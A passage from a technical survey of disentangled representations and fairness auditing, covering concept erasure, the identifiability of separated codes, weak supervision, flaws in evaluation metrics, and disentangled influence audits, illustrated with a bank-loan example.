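where $\beta$ is the difference in repayment rates and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average codes of people who did and didn't repay. The gap is zero only if the repayment rates are equal or the average code doesn't distinguish the outcomes. So when an attribute and an outcome are associated, an eraser that equalises the overall averages must either lose the linear signal for the outcome or leave a trace of the attribute among people with the same outcome.

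He and colleagues found traces of the erased attribute after applying LEACE to codes from four image models, with 85 pairs of face attributes. They also tested codes of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though attackers who saw only the erased codes did worse at detecting tubes than someone guessing from the diagnosis. A variant called TC-LEACE equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead, and it regained most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE. It requires both labels for every patient in the data used to fit it, and it allows the code to reveal whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube.

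The bank's choice between LEACE and TC-LEACE depends on what the auditor objects to. If the score is a linear function of the code, LEACE suits a rule that men and women must have the same average score. TC-LEACE comes closer to satisfying a rule that men and women who would repay equally well should get the same score.

Erasure can also test Mediation, by showing how a model's output changes when an attribute is removed. *LEACE* erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models, working from the first layer to the last because erasing something in one layer changes the input to the next. In LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an earlier eraser, raised it to 3.24, probably because it removed more unrelated information. Both results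 suggest that the model uses parts of speech, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how much else the eraser removes.

### Separating style from topic

A model that identifies authors needs to recognise how they write, but because authors tend to return to the same topics, it may rely on topic instead and attribute any detective story to Arthur Conan Doyle. To avoid this, *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses two encoders, one for style and one for content, and a decoder that rebuilds the text from both codes. The decoder can get the topic from the content code, so the style code doesn't need to include it.

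They first trained the style encoder on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors, so that texts by the same author received similar codes. They then trained the whole model on 132,000 difficult pairs of texts, either by one author on different topics or by different authors on similar topics. A discriminator compares two style codes to predict whether the texts have the same author, or two content codes to predict whether they have the same content, and generates an explanation of its answer.

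Man and colleagues call this training adversarial, but it works the opposite way from Fader Networks. Man and colleagues add the discriminator's loss to the total loss, so training changes the encoders to make the discriminator's task easier. This rewards the style encoder for capturing style. No term directly penalises it for capturing topic, although the difficult pairs make topic a poor predictor of authorship.

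The hardest test used texts from five sources, including board-game reviews, news articles and tutorials. The model ranked the true author among its first eight candidates for 72.2% of texts, compared with 44.8% for the best earlier method. Initial training alone achieved 52.7%. A version with a single encoder reached 58.3%, and one with two encoders but no discriminator reached 66.0%, so the second encoder contributed more than the discriminator. On PAN21, an older benchmark, the model only matched the best earlier method, at 66.2%.

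The style codes also helped detect text written by language models. Given ten samples from a particular generator, the model beat the earlier methods on peer reviews, how-to guides and Wikipedia articles, but on scientific papers it scored 95.1 out of 100, compared with 99.7 for the best earlier method.

These results make it plausible that the style code depends less on topic than earlier codes did. The written explanations are weaker evidence, because the model learned to produce them from examples written by another language model, QwQ-32B, which had no access to the style codes. In one published example, the model correctly attributes two recipe reviews to the same author. Its explanation cites an informal tone and a closing note that begins "Made for", which are features of style, but it also cites the habit of reviewing recipes and suggesting changes to them, which is at least partly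 a matter of topic. The flaw may be only in the explanation, or the style code may still contain information about topic. A classifier trained to predict topic from the style code could help show which is true, but Man and colleagues report no such test.

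## How much supervision a separation needs

Adversarial removal and linear erasure both need labels for the attribute. Labels are expensive, and people can't label a factor they haven't thought of, so researchers have tried to train separated codes on unlabelled data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible without further assumptions.

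### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose photographs vary only in pose, $z_1$, and lighting, $z_2$. The two factors are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. One encoder stores $(z_1, z_2)$. Another turns this pair of numbers by 45 degrees and stores

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The probability of a pair $(z_1, z_2)$ depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, which equals $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, so the two codes have the same distribution. They also rebuild the photographs equally well, because the second decoder can rotate the code back by 45 degrees and then apply the first decoder. But if the pose changes from 0 to 1 while the lighting stays at 0, the first code moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the second moves from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The second code mixes pose and lighting completely, yet the photographs provide no basis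 for choosing the first code over it.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. There are infinitely many ways to rewrite them so that their joint distribution stays the same but every number in the new code depends on every factor. If the factors aren't normal, one can replace each value with the normal value at the same percentile, rotate, and convert back.

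This rules out a method that works for every possible source of data. A method can still work if it makes an assumption that is true of the data. Simon and colleagues propose assumptions of this kind about pixels, and so does *Mechanistic Independence*. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. Their proof covers only independent factors, but they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

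They also tested existing methods in practice. They trained six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with an extra penalty meant to encourage separation, on seven image datasets. For each method and dataset, they used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. This produced more than 12,000 models. Every factor in the datasets had a recorded value, so after training the researchers could score each code with six measures, including the one by Eastwood and Williams.

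The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the separation scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. So a team could train the same network twice, changing only the seed, and get one code that separates the factors fairly well and another that mixes them.

Locatello and colleagues could not reliably identify the well-separated codes without labels. Quantities that require no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the separation scores. Settings that had worked well on other datasets didn't help much either. When the team picked the best setting for one dataset and trained it there again with a new seed, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the measure changed as well.

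These encoders turn a photograph into a bell curve for each number in the code. The penalties reduced correlations between values drawn from those curves, but people normally use the centre of each curve as the code. The researchers compared five of the methods, and with four of them the correlations between the centres generally grew as the penalty increased.

A bank that trained its encoder without labels would therefore need labels to find out whether the code was separated. The datasets were simple, and the range of penalty strengths was fixed in advance, so some methods might do better with more tuning, but tuning also requires labels.

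### Learning from pairs of pictures

A separation can be learned from weaker information than labels. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, trained models on pairs of pictures that share some factors but not others, with no record of which ones. Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm form such a pair, because a few joints will have moved while the rest stayed still.

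Pairs of photographs give a training method a way to choose between the two codes for pose and lighting. Suppose two photographs both have pose 1, but the first has lighting 0 and the second has lighting 1. The separated code is (1, 0) for the first and (1, 1) for the second, so one number stays the same. The rotated code is (0.71, 0.71) for the first and (0, 1.41) for the second, so both numbers change. A training method that rewards codes for keeping some numbers unchanged within each pair will therefore reject the rotated code.

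Locatello and colleagues prove that such pairs determine the separated code under these assumptions:

- The factors are independent and continuous, and all follow the same distribution.
- Factors and pictures correspond one to one, and small changes in either produce small changes in the other.
- Every pair differs in the same number of factors, and that number is known.
- The set of shared factors varies from pair to pair. For every factor, there are two possible sets that have only that factor in common.
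- The data are unlimited, and the trained model reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly.

Each number in the code then corresponds to exactly one factor, although the order of the numbers and their scales remain arbitrary.

These assumptions are demanding. They exclude a person's sex when it is recorded as one of two values, because it is then not continuous. The condition on shared sets also excludes some of the most natural pairs. If there are five factors and each pair differs in only one, every pair shares four, and any two of these shared sets have at least three factors in common. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such pairs, although the method worked best when few factors changed.

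For each pair of pictures, the method compares the two values of every number in the code. It treats a number as shared if the difference between its values is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, and it replaces the two values of each shared number with an average before decoding. A shared number then has the same value for both pictures, so the encoder has to use it for something the pictures have in common.

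Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of pictures with 9,000 trained on single pictures, using five datasets, one of them made with a real robot arm. The models trained on pairs separated the factors clearly better, and they remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to choose the best of the other models. Reconstruction error on pairs also tracked separation well enough to pick good models without labels. Picking them had been the main practical problem with unlabelled training. However, the researchers made the pairs themselves from recorded factor values, so they did not test the method on pairs that arise naturally.

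Naturally occurring pairs may not vary in the way that separation requires. Suppose the bank pairs each customer's transactions from one month with the same customer's transactions from another. The customer's sex and country of birth stay the same in every pair, so the encoder could mix these two factors without the mixing being detectable from the pairs. To separate them, the bank would need to pair transactions from different customers who share one factor but not the other.

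Even a perfectly separated code has no names attached to its numbers, so someone still has to find out what each number stands for. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a doctoral thesis, describes a compromise in which a network first learns a code without labels and then adapts it to labelled factors. The rotation example shows why a few labels might be enough. If a code mixes two factors linearly, two labelled photographs with sufficiently different factor values determine the mixing. A real encoder can mix factors in more complicated ways, and adapting its code then requires more labels.

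### What each kind of information guarantees

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two conditions, consistency and restrictiveness. In a face code, for example, these conditions would apply to the part that is supposed to represent the smile.

- The part is consistent if the smile in the decoded picture stays the same whenever this part stays the same, whatever happens to the rest of the code.
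- The part is restricted to the smile if changing only this part changes nothing in the picture except the smile.

In symbols, let $z_I$ be the part for the smile, $z_R$ the rest of the code, $D$ the decoder, $e_I$ a perfect measurement of the smile in a picture, and $e_R$ a perfect measurement of everything else. Consistency means

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_I(D(z_I, z_R)) - e_I(D(z_I, z_R'))\rVert^2 = 0,$$

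where $z_R$ and $z_R'$ are two random draws of the rest of the code for the same $z_I$. Restrictiveness means

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_R(D(z_I, z_R)) - e_R(D(z_I', z_R))\rVert^2 = 0,$$

where the part for the smile varies and the rest stays fixed. A part disentangles its factor if it meets both conditions. Shu and colleagues define matching conditions for the encoder, under which the true factors vary and the code has to respond correctly.

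Labels for an attribute guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. Suppose faces vary only in sex and expression, and expression is a number that is positive for smiles and negative for frowns. Men and women have the same distribution of expressions, which is symmetric around zero. A code stores the sex label and a second number, which is the expression for men and the expression with its sign reversed for women. The decoder can use the label to recover the correct sign, so it reconstructs every face correctly. No classifier can predict sex from the second number better than chance, so the code would pass the kind of attacker test Elazar and Goldberg used. But changing the label from woman to man while keeping the second number fixed also turns a frown into a smile.

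Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a person's result would have differed had they been of the other sex. Changing the sex value would also change the facial expression, so the auditor would unknowingly compare a frowning woman with a smiling man. Removing an attribute perfectly from the rest of the code is therefore not enough for a clean test.

Shu and colleagues work out which information guarantees which condition.

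| Information about a factor | Guarantee for its part of the code |
|---|---|
| A label for the factor in every picture | Consistency |
| Pairs that share the factor, while everything else may differ | Consistency |
| Pairs ranked by the factor, such as which of two objects is larger | Consistency |
| Pairs that differ in this factor alone | Restrictiveness |
| Labels for the factor and for all other factors | Both |

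The guarantees assume that every factor can be recovered exactly from the picture and that the trained model exactly reproduces the data distribution, including the labels or pairs. The factors need not be independent.

Guarantees can also be combined. If one dataset makes the part of the code for shape and colour together consistent, and another does the same for colour and size, then the colour part is consistent by itself. If every factor's part is consistent, the whole code is disentangled. In the example with the reversed sign, training on pairs of people with the same expression would be enough to fix the code, because it would rule out giving opposite numbers to a man and a woman with the same smile.

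However, content as defined here has no labels. To guarantee that changing the sex value leaves all the content unchanged, the bank would need labels or pairs for every other factor, or pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. Lample and colleagues had no pairs that differed only in glasses, and pairs that differ only in sex are even harder to find.

In practice, labels for one factor often achieve more than the theory guarantees. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, giving each one information about a single factor that guaranteed only one of the two conditions. Models that scored well on one condition usually scored well on the other too. The supervision can't explain this, so they attribute it to the networks' built-in tendencies. They say this pattern has misled researchers into thinking that labels for one factor are sufficient, but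 they don't explain why the tendencies exist. An auditor can't count on the same pattern in a new system, though it may explain why many edits to faces look clean.

### Choosing the alterations

Another source of supervision is data augmentation, which makes altered copies of each picture, for example by shifting it or changing its colours. A network then learns to recognise which copies come from the same original. Whoever chooses the alterations decides what counts as content, because content is whatever the alterations leave unchanged.

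Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, credits von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) with identifying conditions under which this training recovers the content. It recovers the content only as a block. Anything computed from the content by a reversible formula is equally good, so the factors inside the block can still be mixed. For example, an encoder that has to keep a small shape's horizontal and vertical position can store their sum and difference instead, which is the same 45-degree rotation as before.

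Smith's solution is to let the alterations disturb the content as well, by amounts that differ between factors. Suppose each original picture has a recorded strength $s$. Its copies shift horizontally with variance $e^{s}$ and vertically with variance $e^{2s}$. The two shifts are independent. In the code that stores the sum and difference, divided by $\sqrt{2}$ as before, the covariance of the two numbers has the size

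$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|e^{s} - e^{2s}\right|.$$

At $s = 0$ the covariance is zero, and the mixed code looks as good as the separated one. At $s = 1$ the variances are 2.72 and 7.39, and the covariance is 2.34, which gives a correlation of about 0.46. The numbers in the separated code remain independent at every strength, so a method that requires independence among the copies of each picture can distinguish the two codes.

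The theorem behind this requires that the content factors are independent and normally distributed among the copies of any one picture. It also requires that different factor values never produce the same picture, that the originals and the strengths vary widely in every combination, and that style varies in a compatible way. If each factor's variance responds differently to the strengths, the training data determine every factor up to order, scale and an added constant. Factors whose variances respond in the same way stay mixed with each other.

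In Smith's tests on artificial data, the method recovered the factors almost perfectly. On images of simple shapes, it matched the code's numbers to the factors better than training without the designed alterations did. The method requires someone to design an alteration for each factor in advance, though not to specify which number each alteration belongs to. Designing one for position is easy because a program can move a shape across a picture, but no program can alter only the account holder's sex in a year of bank transactions.

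### Separating what a text says from how it says it

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, face a similar problem with text. They want to learn, for example, which features of a course description attract students, and to change a description's style without changing the course. Existing style codes didn't allow this because they also carried content. In simple positive and negative reviews of food and drink, classifiers using two published style codes could tell whether a review was about food or drink with 97% and 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

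Wibisono and Wang train on texts that share content but differ in style, and on others that share style but differ in content. Three losses measure how well the decoder rebuilds each text's original code, how closely the content codes match for texts with the same content, and how closely the style codes match for texts with the same style. They prove that if all three losses are zero, the content code depends only on content and the style code only on style. The proof assumes that every combination of content and style produces a different text code, and that content and style are statistically independent.

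Independence is a strong assumption for real text, where a complaint is more likely to be angry than a recipe is. The proof uses it to ensure that any two contents can occur in a common style, so it may be enough for those combinations to exist. Wibisono and Wang similarly ask, in practice, only that any content could occur with any style, even if some combinations are rare. An optional fourth loss encourages this by joining the style code of one text to the content code of another and checking that the result is close to the codes of some real text. They think separation would be difficult or impossible if every positive review were about food and every negative one about drink.

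The separation worked on the food and drink reviews. A classifier predicted the topic with 100% accuracy from the content code and 52% from the style code. For the adjectives that make up the style, accuracy was 53% from the content code and 100% from the style code.

Learning a style code from pairs failed on 20,000 news headlines. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, had written the second headline in each pair, following instructions to keep the original's style and grammar but make the topic universities, so the style code mostly captured grammar. When the researchers combined a headline about a court ruling on electoral districts with the style of one about cash aid in Togo, the result was "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City", which doesn't mention the court. Pairs define a factor just as labels do, so poorly chosen pairs give the wrong factor even when training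 goes well.

A third test, on restaurant reviews, had mixed results. The researchers rewrote ten reviews in 100 styles each and measured the sentiment, which they counted as content this time. On average, nine of the ten stayed on the same side of neutral, but the tenth, a complaint about oversalted chicken, came out positive.

### When factors really are related

Many methods reward a code whose numbers are independent. Almeida, Letício and colleagues (2026) object in *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* that real concepts, such as "ocean" and "blue", are often correlated, and that forcing them to be independent can distort the structure of the data.

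For example, let $z_1$ be how much ocean a photograph shows and $z_2$ how blue it is. Suppose each follows a standard normal distribution, and they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. Rotating the separated code $(z_1, z_2)$ by 45 degrees gives $u_1$ and $u_2$, which have variances of 0.4 and 1.6 and a correlation of zero. Because they are jointly normal, they are also independent. A method that rewards independence therefore scores the mixed code $(u_1, u_2)$ higher than the separated one, whereas it would score the two equally if $z_1$ and $z_2$ were independent.

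The objection holds for such methods but not for separation in general. Almudévar and Ortega's definition allows a code to keep shape and colour separate even though bananas are usually yellow. Shu and colleagues' conditions also allow this, because they vary the rest of the code only in ways that fit the value held fixed. For the ocean photographs, labels for both factors would select $(z_1, z_2)$ without removing the correlation.

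This reply doesn't work when two factors always occur together in the data. If every ocean photograph were exactly the same shade of blue and no other photograph had that shade, fixing the ocean would fix the blue too. The code could then pass the test of Shu and colleagues without showing what happens when one factor changes alone. Labels wouldn't help, because the labels for ocean and blue would always agree. The bank would have this problem if, for example, all its applicants who had taken parental leave were women. It could train a part of the code on parental leave, but it couldn't learn from its own data what the transactions of a man on parental leave would look like.

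Rare combinations are less of a problem than absent ones, and they may do less harm when the encoder has learned from more varied data than the classifier. Locatello and colleagues trained encoders on varied pairs of pictures, then trained classifiers on labelled data in which one irrelevant factor never changed, such as pictures of only red objects. The classifiers lost accuracy on objects of other colours but still did much better than guessing. They tended to lose less accuracy when the codes were better separated. A bank with unbalanced repayment data might therefore gain from training its encoder on a broader set of accounts.

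Almeida and colleagues choose not to separate factors. In their representation, each number measures how similar a picture is to one example picture from the collection. This preserves natural correlations, and a user can look at the examples to see what the numbers mean. It suits image search, the purpose they built it for. But similarity to a photograph of a blue ocean depends on both the ocean and the blue, so an auditor couldn't tell which one affected a decision.

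### Whether the scores can be trusted

The scores used in the experiments above compare a code with the true factors, and they can be wrong. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on codes built by formula. They knew exactly how each code mixed the factors, so they could attribute any wrong result to the score rather than to training.

One popular score, MCC, matches each number in the code with one factor and averages the correlations. It can't distinguish a mixed code from correlated factors. Suppose a code stores $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $z_2 + 0.5z_1$. If the factors are independent, each number has a correlation of 0.89 with its factor. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9, each correlation rises to 0.99, although the code is just as mixed. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, MCC reached 0.97 for mixed codes.

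The disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams errs in the opposite direction by penalising correlated factors even when the code separates them. It also gave a perfect result to a code that had lost nine of ten factors, because a code that stores only one factor cannot mix it with others. Eastwood and Williams measure lost information with a separate score, but Joshi and colleagues note that papers routinely report a single number.

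A third measure, $R^2$, records how well a linear model predicts the factors from the whole code. It was the most reliable measure when the factors were correlated or the code had more numbers than factors. But it gives the same result for a separated code and a rotated version of it, so it is reliable mainly because it doesn't measure separation.

Long codes and small test sets inflate the scores too. A code of random numbers unrelated to the pictures should have an MCC of zero, but its MCC is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$, where $m$ is the length of the code and $n$ is the number of test examples. With 256 numbers and 100 examples, that is about 0.33, which an auditor with a few labelled cases could easily mistake for partial separation.

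These problems don't overturn the findings of the large studies by Locatello and colleagues, which used short codes and factors that varied independently. The problems matter much more for a bank, whose data have correlated factors and whose code may be long.

The list of factors can itself be a problem when some factors determine others. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that stores just temperature and current has lost nothing, but no one can tell from the scores whether a code has done this or dropped something important. The bank would have the same difficulty if it listed income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, because an auditor couldn't change the ratio while holding the other two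 fixed, however well the code separated them.

Shu and colleagues offer a more direct test of a single attribute that doesn't require the true value of every factor. To test consistency, the auditor encodes pairs of inputs that share the attribute and measures how much the attribute's part of the code differs within each pair, compared with how much it differs between unrelated inputs. Testing restrictiveness requires pairs that differ only in the attribute, which the auditor doesn't have for a year of transactions.

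## Auditing an existing classifier through a separated code

An auditor can train a separated code alongside a bank's existing network and use the code only for testing. Marx and colleagues, in *Disentangling Influence*, call this a disentangled influence audit. The auditor needs data labeled for the attribute and must be able to run the bank's network on altered inputs, but doesn't need to see inside the network.

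### Direct and indirect influence

A feature is a single entry of an input, such as an applicant's income. It has direct influence on a prediction if the model uses it in the calculation, and indirect influence if the model uses a proxy for it. Deleting sex from a bank's data removes only its direct influence.

Marx and colleagues measure direct influence with Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between this input's prediction and the average prediction. The auditor reveals the features one at a time. Features that are still hidden take random values from other inputs, and the auditor records the average prediction at each stage. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders:

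$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over every set of features that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are revealed. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

For example, suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both are 1 for this input. The average prediction is 0.25. Revealing one feature raises it to 0.5, and revealing the other raises it to 1. Each feature adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average of these amounts, 0.375. The Shapley values of the two features add up to 0.75, the difference between the prediction and the average. In a model that only adds features, the order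 makes no difference.

### Decoding before predicting

To measure the indirect influence of a feature $p$, the auditor turns it into direct influence on a slightly different model:

1. Train an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$ by adversarial removal. The encoder produces a code $x'$ that is supposed to contain no trace of $p$, and the decoder rebuilds the whole input from $x'$ and $p$.
2. Put the decoder in front of the audited model $M$. The combination is $M'(p, x') = M(g(p, x'))$.
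3. Encode the inputs and calculate the Shapley value of $p$ for $M'$.
4. Repeat these steps with a new encoder and decoder for each further feature.

The combination $M'$ is a wrapper around the original model $M$. When the auditor changes $p$, the decoder also changes every other feature that depends on $p$, and $M$ makes a prediction from the result. $M'$ therefore responds to $p$ even if $M$ uses only proxies for $p$.

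Marx and colleagues prove that the indirect influence of $p$ on $M$ equals its direct influence on $M'$ if the separation is perfect, so that $x'$ contains no proxy for $p$, and the decoder rebuilds every input exactly.

In the first test, the inputs include two independent numbers, $x$ and $y$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their proxies $2x$, $x^2$, $2y$ and $y^2$. The other inputs are an unrelated number $c$ and its multiples and squares. The model being audited adds $x$ and $y$ and ignores everything else.

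Take an input with $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.4$. The model predicts 1.2, and its average prediction is 1. The direct influence of $x$ is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. The direct influence of $2x$ is 0, because the model doesn't use it. To audit $2x$, one can write a perfect code by hand that stores $y$ and $c$ in $x'$ and keeps $p = 2x$ separate. The decoder halves $p$ to recover $x$, so the wrapper calculates

$$M'(p, x') = \frac{p}{2} + y.$$

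At this input $p$ is 1.6 and its average is 1, so its Shapley value is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, the same as that of $x$.

| Feature | Value | Direct influence | Indirect influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $2x$ | 1.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $x^2$ | 0.64 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $y$ | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| $2y$ | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| $y^2$ | 0.16 | 0 | −0.1 |
| $c$, $2c$, $c^2$ | any | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.2 | 0.6 |

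The direct influences add up to 0.2, the difference between the prediction and the average, but the indirect influences add up to 0.6. Each indirect value comes from a different wrapper, and the same 0.3 is counted in full for $x$ and for each of its two proxies. An auditor can therefore use the scores to compare features, but can't say that sex accounts for 30% of a decision and postcode for another 20%.

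### What happens when the conditions fail

If the encoder leaves $x$ in the code during an audit of $2x$, the decoder can rebuild the input perfectly without using $p$. Changing $p$ then has no effect on the prediction, so the measured influence of $2x$ is 0 instead of 0.3. A trace of an applicant's sex in the code could hide discrimination in the same way.

Poor reconstruction causes a different error. If the decoder returns a value halfway between $x$ and its average, $x = 0.8$ becomes 0.65. The measured influence falls to 0.15, and the wrapper predicts 1.05 instead of 1.2.

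The chain rule from calculus separates the ways in which $p$ can affect a prediction. Let $\hat{x}$ be the rebuilt features other than $p$, and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. A subscript marks the quantity that changes, so $M_p$ is the rate at which the model's output changes with $p$ while its other inputs stay fixed. Then

$$\frac{d\hat{y}}{dp} = M_p + M_{\hat{x}}\,\hat{x}_p + M_{\hat{x}}\,\hat{x}_{x'}\,x'_p.$$

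The first term is the model's direct use of $p$. The second is its use of proxies that the decoder rebuilds from $p$. The third comes from traces of $p$ left in the code, which the audit misses because it holds $x'$ fixed. For $2x$ the terms are 0, ½ and 0, and since $p$ is 0.6 above its average, the influence is again 0.3. The formula in *Disentangling Influence* omits the second term. With perfect separation, it would give $p$ no influence on $2x$, which conflicts with the paper's results, so the omission is probably a slip.

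Marx and colleagues measure three errors to show how far an audit deserves trust. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original input and the rebuilt one. The prediction error is the difference between the audited model's predictions for these two inputs. The disentanglement error compares $p$ with the discriminator's guess $\hat{p}$ over $n$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(p_i - \hat{p}_i)^2}{\operatorname{var}(p)}.$$

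If half of the applicants are women and sex is coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, its variance is 0.25. A discriminator that always guesses 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, and dividing this by the variance gives a disentanglement error of 1. If it guesses 0.7 for women and 0.3 for men, the disentanglement error is 0.36. A value below 1 is evidence of a leak, but a value of 1 doesn't rule one out.

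A large prediction error means that the auditor has examined a different model. Suppose the bank's network scores an application −0.1 and refuses the loan, but scores the decoder's slightly altered version 0.2. The Shapley values would then explain an approval that never happened. A small reconstruction error doesn't prevent this, because the few altered entries may be the ones that most affect the network's score.

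None of the three errors measures whether changing $p$ leaves unrelated properties unchanged. The earlier code that reverses the sign of the expression for women would pass all three checks, yet an audit using it would attribute the influence of a smile to sex.

### Three tests of the audit

In the $x + y$ test, Marx and colleagues compared handwritten codes with learned ones on 5,000 inputs. The handwritten codes gave exactly the expected pattern, and the learned codes gave a noisier version of it. For some inputs, the learned codes attributed influence to $c$, $2c$ or $c^2$, which have none. The prediction error was also high for some inputs in these audits, so it did provide a warning.

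The second test used dSprites, a set of pictures each showing a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The model recognised hearts with 97% accuracy. A direct audit was impossible because the model's inputs were pixels, and no pixel stands for shape or size. The disentangled audit correctly ranked shape first and attributed almost no influence to position, orientation or size. But the influence it attributed to shape was much too small for a model whose only task was to recognise a shape. The reconstruction error was low for most factors, while the other two errors were high. Marx and colleagues think the model was sensitive to small flaws in the rebuilt pictures. The pictures were only 16 by 16 pixels, so a few wrong pixels could easily make a heart look like an ellipse.

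The third test used the Adult Income data, which describe people in the 1994 US census with 14 features. A simple linear classifier predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 and was right for 84.9% of people. Sex had substantially more indirect than direct influence, as one would expect if the classifier used features related to sex. Nationality also had influence that the direct audit missed. But nobody knows the true indirect influences in these data, so the test can't show whether the audit estimated their sizes correctly. For some rare characteristics the disentanglement error was further from 1, which suggests that the audit missed part of their influence.

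Marx and colleagues also tried an older method, BBA, on the Adult data. Most of BBA's influence values were close to zero. Their own method's values varied more, which they consider an advantage. The wider spread may reflect real differences between features, but errors in the learned code could also cause it, as they did for $c$.

The tests are good evidence that the method is useful for finding proxies, but weaker evidence that its exact value for one applicant is reliable, especially when the input is a picture or a year of transactions.

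### Finding factors in pictures without labels

The disentangled influence audit requires the auditor to name and label an attribute first. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from the classifier instead. The method alters a picture in several ways, each of which changes the classifier's answer, and a person then looks at what changed in the picture.

A generator takes a picture, a concept number $k$ and a target probability $\alpha$, and must alter the picture so that the classifier assigns it probability $\alpha$. With a smile classifier, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for the first concept gives a series of pictures to which the classifier assigns an increasing probability of a smile. A second concept should produce the same increase by changing the picture in a different way.

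Five terms in the training loss push the generator towards useful pictures:

- The classifier's probability for the altered picture should match $\alpha$.
- If $\alpha$ equals the probability for the original, the picture should stay the same.
- Altering a picture and then reversing the change should give back the original.
- Another network should be unable to tell altered pictures from real photographs.
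- A further network, the disentangler, should be able to tell from the pictures before and after a change which concept the generator used.

Training uses the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each pixel. The auditor therefore needs more than the ability to run the finished classifier, so a bank or other company would have to cooperate.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared DISSECT with an earlier method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. They extended the earlier method to produce several concepts but did not add a disentangler. The comparison used three classifiers with known flaws or rules. The first approved pictures of three-dimensional scenes if the object was red or the floor was cyan. The second classified artificial pictures of skin lesions as benign or as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In its training data, surgical markings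 appeared more often with melanoma. The third detected smiles, but in its training photographs all the smiling people, and nobody else, had blond hair or a fringe.

DISSECT identified the red object and the cyan floor as separate concepts, while both concepts from the extended earlier method showed the same change. In the skin pictures, DISSECT's concepts included uneven shapes, jagged borders and mixed colours, as well as the misleading surgical markings. For the smile classifier, one concept mainly made the hair blond and the other added a fringe. In each test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues then trained another classifier to identify which concept had produced an altered picture.

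| Pictures | Correctly identified, extended earlier method (%) | Correctly identified, DISSECT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional scenes | 30.3 | 100.0 |
| Artificial skin lesions | 0.7 | 74.6 |
| Celebrity faces | 15.2 | 96.1 |

Both methods could change the original classifier's answer reliably, so the gain came from finding different routes to the same answer.

However, distinct changes may each mix several factors. For example, one concept might make someone's hair blonder and add a fringe, while another makes it blonder and removes a fringe. The disentangler could easily distinguish them, even though each mixes hair colour and fringe. This is the rotation problem again, and the classifier under test doesn't necessarily solve it. In the three-dimensional scenes, DISSECT sometimes changed different combinations of colours when changing a single colour wasn't enough to reverse the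 classifier's decision.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues planted the flaws themselves, so they knew what to look for. They warn that DISSECT may miss biases and that some of its concepts may have no clear meaning. They also did not test whether other people would interpret the concepts the same way.

### Asking doctors to name the differences

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, and asked doctors to name the attributes. Two of the classifiers were consumer smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a machine-learning competition.

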